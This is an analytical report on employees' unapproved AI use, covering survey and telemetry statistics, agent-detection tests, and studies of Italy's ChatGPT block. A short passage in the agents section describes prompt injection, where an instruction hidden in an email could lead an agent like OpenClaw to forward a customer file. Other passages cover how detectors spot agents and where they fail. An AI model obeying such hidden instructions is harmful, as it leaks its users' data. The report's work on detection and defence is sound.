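Fear of falling behind is another motive. Nearly half of the employees in the Melbourne study worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. Gillespie told HR Grapevine (2025) that there was "pressure to use these tools just to keep up", and that people hide their use when employers ban the tools.

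In PagerDuty's survey, 33% of AI users said they would hide their use to avoid scrutiny from managers or leaders, 30% because of restrictive policies, and 29% because they weren't sure it was allowed. Another 29% said they wouldn't hide it. The question was hypothetical, so the answers don't measure how many people have hidden their use. When PagerDuty offered a choice between using AI without telling anyone and risking a refusal, 39% preferred to say nothing. Most employees would apparently rather ask, and 70% in the Lenovo survey said stricter policies on AI use would reassure them.

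### Senior staff and tolerant managers

Senior people seem to use unapproved AI more than their staff do. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports that 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey said they used it, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals. The survey covered only 1,003 people, so it probably included few executives, and its overall figure already looks too high. But other surveys suggest the same pattern. BlackFog found that 69% of presidents and top executives put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. In PagerDuty's survey, 46% of senior leaders would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk a refusal, compared with 39% overall.

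Senior people also use AI more, which gives them more opportunities to break the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because high earners in the Melbourne study were more likely to break policy even after the researchers accounted for frequency of use. Another possible reason, based on the decision model described earlier, is that executives value their time more and probably have less to fear from a penalty. They may also have the authority to approve a tool, in which case "unapproved" may only mean that nobody completed the paperwork.

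In PagerDuty's survey, 86% of respondents believed their company had AI policies, but 81% thought the company had different rules for leaders or applied its rules to them differently.

Many managers appear to tolerate the practice. Of the employees using unapproved tools in the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager supported it and another 16% said their manager didn't care, according to *Shadow AI is the silent data risk taking over workplaces*. In BlackFog's survey, only 21% expected their employer to "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was finished on time. Both figures can be right because BlackFog asked all its respondents about their employer, while Cybernews's percentages cover only people already using unapproved tools and describe their direct manager. A manager under pressure to deliver may welcome a tool that the company's security department doesn't know about.

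This tolerance makes survey answers harder to interpret. An account manager whose boss has said a personal ChatGPT account is fine may honestly tell a pollster that the employer approves. The tolerance also fits Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance. But in all these surveys employees described their managers' attitudes, and the managers might describe them differently.

### How far the answers support the speed explanation

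Surveys provide good evidence that employees value speed and that many would accept some risk to get it. They provide much less evidence that employees turn to shadow AI because approved tools are slow to get or use, since most of the questions compare working with AI to working without it. To test that explanation, researchers would have to compare an unapproved tool with the approved one, including any wait for permission.

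PagerDuty's 44% comes closest to showing that slow approved routes push people to other tools, since those people had an approved tool and went around it. But they cited its limitations, which could mean that it was slow, gave poor answers or refused certain files. A faster answer wouldn't necessarily help the 39% who would rather say nothing than risk a refusal. The 22% without any employer-provided tool fit the explanation better, if only because they had no approved route to use.

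The reasons people give afterwards may also be excuses, like those described earlier. A pollster who asks whether risky tools are worth using "if" they save time suggests saving time as a reason before respondents can give their own.

Even sincere answers may not explain why some workers use personal accounts and others don't. If, for example, 60% of people who use personal accounts and 60% of those who use only managed accounts said speed mattered most to them, speed would not explain why one group broke the rules. None of these surveys compares the two groups' reasons.

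A more useful survey would ask all employees how long their last request for an AI tool took and, separately, which accounts they had used that month. If people who had waited three weeks used personal accounts far more often than people in similar jobs who had waited a day, the speed explanation would look much stronger. Slow companies might still be badly run in other ways, so the best test would be for a company to speed up approval in some randomly chosen departments and see whether their staff stopped using personal accounts.

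## What company networks and devices record

Companies can count AI use with the software that monitors their networks and laptops, and several security providers publish statistics from their customers' records. These records show what people did on monitored devices, whereas survey results depend on what employees remember, understand and admit. But the statistics still depend on how each provider defines an AI service, a personal account and sensitive data.

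### How the software counts AI use

Suppose the account manager with the customer dispute opens ChatGPT on a work laptop and attaches the file. The monitoring software first has to recognize ChatGPT as an AI service by comparing the web address with a catalogue. Netskope, which sells web gateways and other security software, says in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* that its catalogue grew from 317 generative AI applications to more than 1,600 in a year. A new service that isn't in the catalogue may look like any other website. The address also helps show whether a person or a program is using the AI, because other software reaches OpenAI's models through a different address from ChatGPT's website.

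Monitoring software then has to determine whether the account is personal or corporate. For ChatGPT, the web address isn't enough to tell, so the software must see the login, either by decrypting the traffic or by running inside the browser. LayerX, which sells browser monitoring, argues that tools outside the browser can't distinguish the two types of account. That is probably an overstatement, since Netskope inspects web traffic and publishes separate figures for each type.

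A work email address doesn't prove that the employer manages the account, because anyone can use one to sign up for a free plan. According to Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), 14.4% of AI conversations under a corporate email address ran on a personal licence. Akamai, an internet security company, took its figures from LayerX, which it had recently bought. Akamai also says that AI providers were training public models on this data, but browser records can show only that consumer terms probably applied.

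Last, data loss prevention (DLP) software checks the content. The usual methods, according to Akamai, include searching for patterns, such as card numbers, and for words on a list, such as the code names of secret projects. The software can also compare a file with "fingerprints" of documents the company has registered as confidential. It records each match as an event.

The account manager's file would trigger an event if the company had registered it or had a rule about customer names. If the account manager described the dispute from memory in a few short prompts, the prompts might not match anything. Akamai makes a similar point about confidential information that employees spread over many harmless-looking messages.

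### How many people, and through which accounts

The American telecommunications company Verizon found in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. It defined regular use as accessing an AI platform at least once every 15 days. The report also found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, down slightly from 72%. If the 45% and 67% figures describe the same workforce, about 30% of all employees used such accounts.

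Netskope's records run from October 2024 to October 2025, almost the same period as Verizon's. Among people who used AI, 47% used personal accounts, 62% used accounts their organization managed, and 9% used both. But only 15% of all users in Netskope's average organization used AI applications in a given month, so those with personal accounts made up about 7% of the workforce.

As a share of all employees, Verizon's figure for personal accounts is about four times Netskope's, a much larger gap than the one between the headline figures of 67% and 47%.

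| | Netskope | Verizon | Akamai, using LayerX data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI | 15% monthly | 45% at least every 15 days | 18% weekly, 30% monthly |
| Use of personal accounts | 47% of AI users | 67% of AI users | 47% of AI conversations |
| Whose records | Netskope's customers | Contributors not named for these figures | LayerX's customers, number not given |

Part of the difference may come from how each company defines use. Verizon counts access to an AI platform, while Akamai's chart covers people who wrote a prompt, so someone who opened a chatbot without writing anything would appear only in Verizon's count. The rest presumably comes from differences between their customers.

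Almost a hundred organizations contribute data to Verizon's report, but Verizon warns that fewer of them supply the data on topics other than incidents and breaches. CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* attributes both the 45% and the 67% to browser records from Keep Aware, one of the contributors. If that is right, the figures describe the customers of one browser-monitoring company. Verizon also lists LayerX and Akamai as contributors, but not Netskope, so Netskope's data is a more independent check on Verizon's figures.

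Akamai's 47% is a share of conversations, so it does not confirm Netskope's figure, which is a share of users. Suppose that 47 of 100 AI users have personal accounts and hold 10 conversations each, while the other 53 have managed accounts and hold 30 each. Personal accounts would then produce only 23% of the conversations. Heavy users have a large effect on a count of conversations. The average user in LayerX's data had 36, but the top 5% had at least 144 each and so produced at least a fifth of the total.

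The share of conversations under personal identities also varies by product. It was more than 60% for ChatGPT, compared with about 9% for Microsoft 365 Copilot and 2% for Gemini Enterprise. The difference is unsurprising, since the last two are products for organizations. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) attributes 55% of all the conversations to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT accounted for roughly three quarters of those under personal identities.

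Some of this use isn't shadow AI because it isn't for work. For example, an employee might use a personal ChatGPT account on a corporate device to ask for a recipe. None of the three providers separates private use from work use in these figures.

### What a violation is

In the average organization in Netskope's data, 3% of AI users committed 223 data policy violations a month. In the top quarter of organizations, 13% of AI users committed an average of 2,100. Source code made up 42% of the violations, regulated data such as health and financial records 32%, and intellectual property such as contracts and internal research 16%.

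Netskope's chart labels the average of 223 violations as a median. It can't be a mean, because if a quarter of organizations had 2,100 violations each, the mean for all of them would be at least 525, even if the rest had none. The 223 probably covers only organizations that check for violations. Netskope says that half of organizations have no enforceable data protection policies for AI applications, and those organizations would record few violations or none, which would pull the median for the whole group close to zero.

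Each organization also writes its own rules for what counts as a violation. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employee prompts a month that contain a customer's name. One company forbids customer names in chatbots and records 1,000 violations, while the other searches only for card numbers and records five. The second company looks much safer, although its employees behave the same way.

The 223 isn't a count of shadow AI incidents either, because it can include forbidden data that employees put into approved tools.

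False alarms can also inflate the count. The typical organization in Netskope's data sent 18,000 prompts a month. Suppose 100 of them contain something confidential and the software catches 80. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 17,900, that adds 179 false alarms. The company would record 259 violations, fewer than a third of them real.

Over the year, violations doubled while the number of AI users tripled and the number of prompts grew sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two thirds. Netskope concludes that many leaks went undetected because so many organizations lack enforceable policies. Leaks very likely did go undetected, but organizations without such policies missed leaks the year before too. Undetected leaks could explain the falling rate only if AI use grew faster in those organizations, or in forms the software detects badly. The rate may also have fallen because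 new users mostly asked harmless questions.

Verizon's DLP data covers far more events but includes less detail about the organizations behind them. AI tools were the third most common destination in events where employees sent data somewhere untrusted without malicious intent, and their share had quadrupled from the year before. The AI figures cover 858,440 events, about a fifth of roughly 4.3 million. Source code was by far the most common type of data, followed by images and structured data. Research or technical documentation was involved in 3.2% of the events.

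Netskope and Verizon both rank source code first, which makes sense because programmers have an obvious use for chatbots. LayerX found sensitive data in 6.48% of AI conversations and personal data, such as names and email addresses, in 5.81%. Its other two categories are financial data and IT and security data. It has no separate category for source code, so its results differ from the others partly because of what it chose to look for.

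The LayerX and Netskope totals are close, but probably by luck. At LayerX's average of about five prompts per conversation, Netskope's 18,000 prompts a month would be roughly 3,500 conversations. If 6.48% of those contained sensitive data, that would be 229, almost the same as Netskope's 223. But LayerX mostly found personal data, while Netskope's largest category was source code, so they can't have been counting the same events.

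### How 45% became a figure for unapproved use

Verizon's 45% includes employees who use a chatbot their employer bought. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) describes the 45% as regular users of AI "(authorized or not)". The same paragraph opens with unauthorized services and gives the 67% first, so a hurried reader could mistake the 45% for a measure of shadow AI.

Several outlets misreported Verizon's figure for AI use, "authorized or not", as a figure for shadow AI alone. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* reported that the use of "unapproved shadow AI tools" had tripled to 45% of the workforce. Current Analysis' *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported the same rise in "employees using shadow AI", and Verdict published nearly identical text. Nasstar's *Shadow AI triples in a year* made the mistake in its headline, and LayerX made it too, despite contributing data to Verizon's report. Data Privacy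 and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) kept "authorized or not" when it quoted the figure.

In a company of 1,000 people that matched Verizon's figures, 450 would use AI regularly, about 300 of them through non-corporate accounts and the other 150 only through corporate ones. The misreported version counts all 450 as users of unapproved tools. A better starting estimate is 300, though that includes people asking private questions and people whose employer permits personal accounts.

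LayerX also cited the 45% as evidence that bans don't work, because the figure includes companies with bans. But Verizon doesn't give separate figures for those companies, and a company whose ban worked perfectly would also be included and would lower the overall figure.

Other figures changed in similar ways. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #493* (2026) says that 67% of "users in companies" use non-corporate AI tools. Verizon's percentage covers only people who use AI, and it refers to their accounts, not their tools. If 67% is read as a share of everyone in the company, it is more than double what Verizon's figures imply.

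Akamai measured the share of AI conversations held under personal identities, but the title of its announcement, *Nearly Half of Enterprise AI Use Bypasses Corporate Security*, presents this as the share of use that escapes security. Yet Akamai could count those conversations only because security software on the companies' side had recorded them.

At least one publisher corrected the mistake. The web page *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned* originally gave Verizon's 45% as the share of employees using unsanctioned tools. According to the correction, Verizon tracked how often employees used AI, not whether their employer had approved it. The page now gives the 49% from BlackFog's survey, which did measure unsanctioned use. The two percentages are close only by coincidence.

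### Who and what the records miss

Every provider counts its own customers, and the results can differ widely. Cyberhaven is unusually open about the sample for its *AI Risk Report 2026* (2026): 222 companies with hundreds of thousands of employees. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report Six Month Update* (2026) counted an average of 47.6 generative AI applications per company in the first half of 2026, while Netskope's average for 2025 was 8. Growth over a few months can't explain a sixfold difference, particularly as Cyberhaven's own figure was slightly higher a year earlier. Cyberhaven probably has larger customers, a broader definition of an application, or both.

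Customer samples could mislead in either direction. Companies that buy monitoring software may have stricter rules and better company-approved tools than others, which would make personal accounts rarer. But some may have bought it because their employees were already using chatbots heavily.

Personal phones are a more serious gap, since half of the respondents in PagerDuty's survey had used personal devices to complete work with AI. This gap can also distort trends, such as the large drop Netskope recorded over the year in the share of AI users with personal accounts. Some of those users may have moved to their phones rather than to a managed account, especially if they knew their employer had started checking.

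Counts of employees' AI use can miss browser extensions, small programs that employees add to their browsers, even on a work laptop. Verizon found that in the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorized AI extensions. Many of these collect the content of the pages a person visits, including internal ones. Software that checks only for pastes and uploads doesn't record this collection, because the employee doesn't paste or upload anything.

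### Where records and surveys agree

Records and surveys differ less on overall AI use than the headlines suggest. LayerX found that 48% of employees had used AI at least once during the longest period it measured, and 53% of Gallup's American respondents said they used it at least a few times a year. The gap is wider for frequent use. In LayerX's data, 18% of employees used AI weekly, while 32% of Gallup's respondents said they used it at least a few times a week. Some of Gallup's respondents may have counted AI use on their phones or AI features in other software, and people may also overestimate how often they use it. But the providers' figures differ from each other even more than LayerX's differ from Gallup's, so the records can't serve as a neutral check on the surveys.

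The figures on sensitive data look irreconcilable at first. In the Melbourne study, 48% of people who used AI at work had uploaded company information to a public AI tool, whereas only 3% of Netskope's AI users broke a data policy in a given month. Part of the explanation is the period. If a different 3% broke a rule each month, at random, the share who had done so at least once in a year would be

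1 − 0.97^12 ≈ 0.31

or 31%. If the same people did it every month, the share would stay at 3%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because Verizon's contributors report that a small group of employees usually commits many of the violations. The rest of the gap could come from the wording, since "company information" includes a great deal that no DLP rule covers, and from uploads on personal devices.

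Records show little about employees' reasons, but some of Netskope's data is relevant to the claim that people turn to unapproved tools because the approved route is slower. It found that 9% of AI users used both a managed and a personal account, so they had an approved route and still went elsewhere some of the time. This group had grown from 4% of AI users a year earlier, and Netskope concludes that companies need to offer more convenience or better features. But managed accounts became much more common over the same year, and the share of their users who also had a personal account fell slightly, from 16% to 15%. The logs also don't show whether an employee used a personal account because the company's chatbot was too slow, because they preferred another model, or for a personal task such as planning a holiday.

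## Unapproved AI agents: a growth model and a detection test

In most of the use counted so far, a person types into a chatbot and decides what to do with the reply. With an AI agent, software carries out the model's reply, sends the result back to the model and repeats this until the task is done. A company therefore has to consider what the agent does on the computer and what it leaves there, as well as where the data goes.

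Suppose the account manager installs an agent on the work laptop and asks it for a summary of all open disputes every Friday. The agent reads the customer folder, installs a small program for opening old spreadsheets, and writes a script that sends new correspondence to a language model every week. The account manager has probably never read the script. A few months later, the account manager may have stopped using the agent while the script still sends customer correspondence to the model every Friday.

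### What changes when the tool acts

An agent on an employee's laptop normally has the employee's permissions, so it can change or delete files as well as read them. The company's logs may also record its actions under the employee's name, which makes it harder to tell whether the employee or the agent did something.

Some agents also bring in code from elsewhere. OpenClaw, a free agent that people install on their own computers, can download and run add-ons called skills, according to Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026). It can also read text from strangers, such as incoming email, while it has access to the user's accounts. This combination is dangerous because a language model may treat an instruction hidden in an email as the user's own. A chatbot that made this mistake might write a misleading summary, but an agent could forward a customer file.

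Canale and Soulis also count the scripts, automations and programs that an agent leaves behind as shadow IT. Most of these, such as a script that renames files, can't create anything further. But a script that calls a language model and carries out the model's output is itself an agent, and could produce more scripts without anyone asking for them.

This can happen even if the company approved the first agent, since approving a coding assistant doesn't mean approving every automation it writes. A survey asking employees which AI tools they use would miss these automations, and employees may not know about them.

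Some evidence suggests that agents and the software that connects to them have spread beyond official inventories, at least among programmers. Canale and Soulis cite a count by Snyk, a security company, covering nearly 10,000 developer environments. In that count, 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a small program that connects an agent to files, databases or other services. Some of those servers were missing from the companies' central inventories. Snyk sells software for finding them, and developers are unusually likely to use agents, so the figure is a poor guide to how common MCP servers are in workplaces such as insurance offices.

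### The restrictions on OpenClaw

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched OpenClaw in November 2025 under a different name. Users can send it instructions through WhatsApp or Slack, and it can clear an inbox, manage a calendar or check in for a flight. By early February 2026, the large Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told staff not to use it at work.

The best evidence is from Kakao, which confirmed the restriction publicly. A representative told Seo (*AI Freely Controls Computers*, 2026) that the company had issued a notice restricting OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices to protect its information. Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* reports similar notices at the other two companies. Both articles call these measures bans, but Kakao's statement covers only its own network and devices, so an employee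 could apparently still run OpenClaw on a home computer.

In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The details come from anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report, which The Star carried as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some notices barred certain employees from installing it even on personal phones connected to the company's network, while others only required approval first. Several organizations had to report existing installations so they could be checked and possibly removed.

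Around the time of the warning, several local governments in China were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on OpenClaw. Tencent and other companies were also releasing their own versions.

Within a few months of OpenClaw's launch, large employers were concerned enough about unapproved agents to restrict their use. These restrictions don't indicate how many employees had installed OpenClaw, because a cautious security department might send such a notice before finding a single installation. None of these reports describes a leak at the companies concerned. The Australian leaders whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed in the same months knew of no unapproved agents.

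### A model of how unapproved items build up

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make shadow IT grow much faster, and they use a simple model of the number of unapproved items, such as tools, scripts and automations, to show when this would happen. For ordinary shadow IT, employees add some items each month, and a fixed share of the existing ones disappears because the company removes them or people abandon them. As the total grows, more items disappear each month, so the total eventually levels off.

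With agents, some of the items can make new ones. The model becomes

next month's stock = g × this month's stock + new items made by users

where

g = 1 − δ + σφ

Here δ is the share of items retired each month, φ is the share of items that are agents, and σ is the number of new items each agent creates in a month. If σφ is greater than δ, agents create items faster than the company and its staff retire them, so g is above 1 and the stock grows exponentially.

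Suppose σφ is 0.10. This would be the case if a fifth of all items were agents and each created one new item every two months. Suppose also that users make 0.5 new items per employee each month. If 5% of items are retired each month, g is 1.05. An average item then lasts 20 months and adds two more in that time, so the stock grows without limit. If 15% are retired, g is 0.95, and an average item lasts less than seven months and adds only about two thirds of another. The stock stops growing when the items retired equal the items added:

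0.15 × stock = 0.10 × stock + 0.5

which gives 10 items per employee.

The table shows items per employee, starting from zero. In this simplified version, everyone uses an agent from the first month, whereas Canale and Soulis let adoption rise gradually.

| After | 5% retired a month | 10% retired a month | 15% retired a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 22.3 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
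| 3 years | 47.9 | 18.0 | 8.4 |
| 5 years | 176.8 | 30.0 | 9.5 |

The three companies would look fairly similar in the first year, so a company that counted its unapproved scripts after a few months couldn't easily tell which path it was on. The result is also very sensitive to the retirement rate near the threshold. If 12% of items were retired each month, the stock would settle at 25 per employee, but at 11% it would settle at 50.

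Offering staff a good approved agent would reduce the number of people who use unapproved ones, and so the number of new items made by users. In the model, this lowers the level at which a stable stock settles, but it can't stop exponential growth once g is above 1. With 5% retired, halving the number of users would eventually delay the growth by about 14 months. If the model were right, a company above the threshold would have to find and remove what the agents had left, as well as make the approved route faster.

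There is little reason yet to think any company is in this position. Canale and Soulis chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not fit it to any data. They know of no measurement of σ and don't claim any organization is above the threshold. They cite evidence that people increasingly use agents for tasks that change something, such as editing a file, but an agent can edit thousands of files without creating another agent.

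The formula also produces exponential growth whenever g is above 1, but in a real company people would run out of useful tasks to automate, and the language model bills would attract attention. The model also treats φ as fixed. If agents mostly write ordinary scripts, the share of items that are agents could fall as the scripts pile up, and growth would slow. Finally, the model counts every item equally, although one forgotten automation with access to payroll may matter more than a hundred scripts that rename files.

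The useful part of the model is the comparison between σφ and δ, because it shows what a company would need to measure. Both are hard to measure without a way to find agents.

### Programs that behave like agents

A company can look for commercial agents by searching its laptops for known program names. This doesn't work for a short script an employee wrote, because the computer's records may show only that Python, a common programming language, was running.

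Security software often catches unknown programs by their behaviour instead. An agent keeps a connection to an outside service and runs commands on the computer, but many harmless programs do the same. When a programmer installs a software package, for example, the installer downloads files over an encrypted connection and then runs commands to set them up.

Canale and Soulis make the problem precise with a "behavioural twin". They take a script that contacts an AI service and runs commands, and replace only the AI service, for example with a public index of Python packages. The new program starts the same processes, makes connections at the same times and runs the same commands, but doesn't use AI. A detector that looks only at this behaviour must classify both programs the same way, so it will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about its twin.

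The argument holds by definition, so its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs are close to being twins. It also doesn't rule out better behavioural detectors, since Canale and Soulis tested only two simple rules. Language models send their answers in a stream of small pieces, and a detector that recognized this pattern might tell a real agent from other software.

Their own program, Agent Detector, also checks which service is at the other end of the connection, using a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It then checks whether the program that made the connection is also running commands. It also looks for installed AI tools, their settings and traces of recent use. It doesn't read prompts or the contents of files.

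### What the test found

The test used 12 synthetic agents, 9 harmless workloads, and 3 AI components that were not agents, such as a program that contacted a model but had no tools. The harmless workloads were three behavioural twins, five common programming tasks, and one loop that had inherited an AI-related setting. Canale and Soulis ran the whole set five times on one Windows workstation with an ordinary user's rights, and again with an administrator's.

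The synthetic agents contacted real AI services with an invalid key, received a refusal, and ran harmless commands on a timer, all without a working language model. This is a reasonable way to test whether a detector recognizes the agents' connections and processes, but it does not reproduce the irregular way people use real agents.

The table shows how many programs of each kind the detectors flagged in most of the five runs with an ordinary user's rights.

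| Detector | Agents (of 12) | AI components (of 3) | Harmless workloads (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour rule for scripting programs | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule for any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. On the same workstation, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and part of Windows itself. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins because it detected that they were not contacting an AI service, which is good evidence that identifying the service a program contacts helps. The list of names scored zero because none of the synthetic agents was a known product, but it did find the real AI tools installed on the machine.

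Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and with administrator rights it missed one of them every time. Canale and Soulis also changed two of its rules after seeing earlier results. One change removed a false alarm about the harmless loop, and the other let it recognize four agents it had been missing. They acknowledge that those five cases are no longer a fair test. The remaining cases are eight agents and eight harmless workloads, all of which they designed themselves.

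Nine harmless workloads are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if they had been a random sample, zero false alarms in nine would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 34%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Data scientists and system administrators run many programs that the test didn't include.

Timing is probably the biggest practical limit. The test scanned each agent within seconds of its start, but the detector normally scans once an hour. For some providers, the information that links a connection to an AI service is available for only a few minutes. In a separate experiment, Canale and Soulis scanned an agent that worked on and off, and detected it in 15 of 40 scans. If each hourly scan independently had the same chance of success, the detector would almost certainly detect such an agent over eight hours, but would probably miss one that ran for a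 single hour. It can also miss agents that use a service it can't identify or that run outside the part of the computer it can inspect. It can't detect agents that run entirely in the cloud or on an employee's own device.

An AI coding agent ran the test programs. In the first attempt, Agent Detector correctly attributed one of them to the coding agent, which had started it, and Canale and Soulis had to change the set-up to keep this from distorting the results. This is a small example of why it can be difficult to decide who is responsible for a program that an agent started.

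### Why it notifies people instead of blocking the agent

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a window that lists the AI tools it found, marks each one as approved or not, and links to the company's policy. The employee has to tick a box before closing the window. The company keeps a record of the acknowledgement, and the window returns after every scan until the agent is gone.

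Canale and Soulis give three reasons for this design. A company that blocks agents before it can see them properly may push people towards personal devices. Most employees who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists. And companies already have software that can block programs or websites, so the detector can supply it with evidence instead of duplicating it.

Microsoft took a different approach to OpenClaw, announcing in May 2026 that some customers could see which of their devices were running it and block the common ways of running it (Microsoft, 2026). The feature appears on a page called Shadow AI, and Microsoft initially listed OpenClaw as the only agent it covered. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft later added detection for other named agents and that, according to Microsoft's guidance, the scans run without notifying employees. Such scans can give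 the security team a list of devices running these agents, but employees who don't know the policy won't learn it from them.

There is a good case for blocking some agents, however. A notice that follows an hourly scan could arrive long after an agent has deleted a folder or sent a file to someone. Relying on notices makes more sense for a coding assistant that a programmer supervises than for an agent that reads strangers' emails and has access to the company's accounts.

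It is also unclear whether the notices work. The test measured whether the detector found agents, and no employees took part, so there is no evidence on how many people would remove an agent after seeing the window. An hourly interruption uses up some of each employee's compliance budget, and many people would probably learn to tick the box without reading. The notice also doesn't make the approved tool better or faster, although people can learn from it that the tool exists.

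Notifying employees doesn't remove the privacy problem either. Canale and Soulis point out that hourly records of an active agent gradually form a timeline of when someone works with it. Those records can also mislead, because two AI products on the test machine had background services that ran whether or not anyone was using them. In France, employers with at least 50 staff must consult the works council before introducing this kind of monitoring. Canale and Soulis recommend first running the detector without showing notices, so that the company can find false alarms and complete its list of approved tools before it interrupts anyone.

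## What happens under a ban: natural and controlled experiments

Canale and Soulis tested their detector on programs, so it is still unclear how people respond to losing a tool. The closest thing to a test on people began on Friday 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept ChatGPT throughout, so researchers could compare them with programmers in Italy.

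### Two days of fewer releases

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to follow 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that other people can install.

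To separate the effect of the block from other changes, they subtracted the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

This removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally. Among users who listed a company or other organization on their profile, the daily chance of publishing a release rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France between the last Monday and Tuesday before the block and the first Monday and Tuesday after it. In Italy it fell by 1.0 point. This 1.2-point difference is half of the average chance of 2.4%. Over the next three working days, the difference was too small to detect. Users who listed no organization showed no clear effect at any point, and total activity on GitHub did not change measurably in either group.

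The 50% fall is less solid than it sounds. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organization, and on an ordinary day about 2.4% of them, or 23 people, would publish a release. The result depends on about a dozen missing releases a day for two days, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 9% to one of 91%. Kreitmeir and Raschky also made 16 comparisons, covering four measures in two groups over two periods, and only this one was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 comparisons.

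The evidence that Italians looked for a way around the block is stronger. The block depended on a user's location, so people could get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises location. Kreitmeir and Raschky used searches in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. On Google's index of search interest, actual searches were 52.2 points above that estimate on the first working day and 20.6 points above it on average over that week. The index doesn't measure the share of Italians who looked for a VPN.

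Some people who searched for VPNs may only have been curious after reading the news and never used one. But the number of people in Italy using Tor bridges also rose by about 9%. Bridges are unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points, which firewalls can identify more easily, hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people chose bridges to reduce the risk of ChatGPT blocking them, but a website can detect only where a connection leaves Tor, not where it enters, so a bridge would not have helped. Both sets of figures cover all internet users in Italy, not only programmers.

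Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers lost two days finding a workaround and then carried on as before. This may be right, but programmers could also have recovered by going back to search engines and help forums. The GitHub records don't show who was using ChatGPT before, during or after the block.

### Later studies of the same block

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries and finds no measurable effect on overall output. The main results no longer include releases as a separate measure. The new study therefore supersedes the 50% fall reported in the first paper, but the VPN results are unchanged.

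The new paper also reports that less experienced users in Italy were about 8% more likely to do productive work on a given day after losing ChatGPT, and that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced users closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or other problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code and that they couldn't spot the errors. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also mention that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. When they corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, the rise in accepted changes remained statistically significant, but the 8% rise in activity did not.

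*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data on 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. It counted new projects, code changes and proposed changes each week, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week and by 6.4% over the whole block. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2%, while more experienced groups showed no significant change.

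| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the block studied | First five working days in the main comparisons | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Any release that day | Any productive work that day | Amount of work that week |
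| Overall result | Releases halved for two days among users with an organization | No measurable change in output | 6.4% fall |
| Newer users | No significant fall in releases | 8% more likely to be active | 15.2% fall among novices |

### Why the estimates differ

The length of the study period can't fully explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days may be too short to see the effect of losing a tool, because programming involves cycles of design, testing and feedback. But their own estimate shows an 8.7% fall in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

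The two studies also use different measures. If a programmer makes two code changes in a day instead of ten, Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure still counts that person as active, while Bonabi and colleagues would record an 80% fall. But Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results are similar when they count actions.

The two teams also define inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky include every account opened since the start of 2017, so some of their less experienced users had been on GitHub for six years. Bonabi and colleagues define novices as the newest quarter of accounts. Account age is a rough measure of skill, since a veteran programmer can open a new account.

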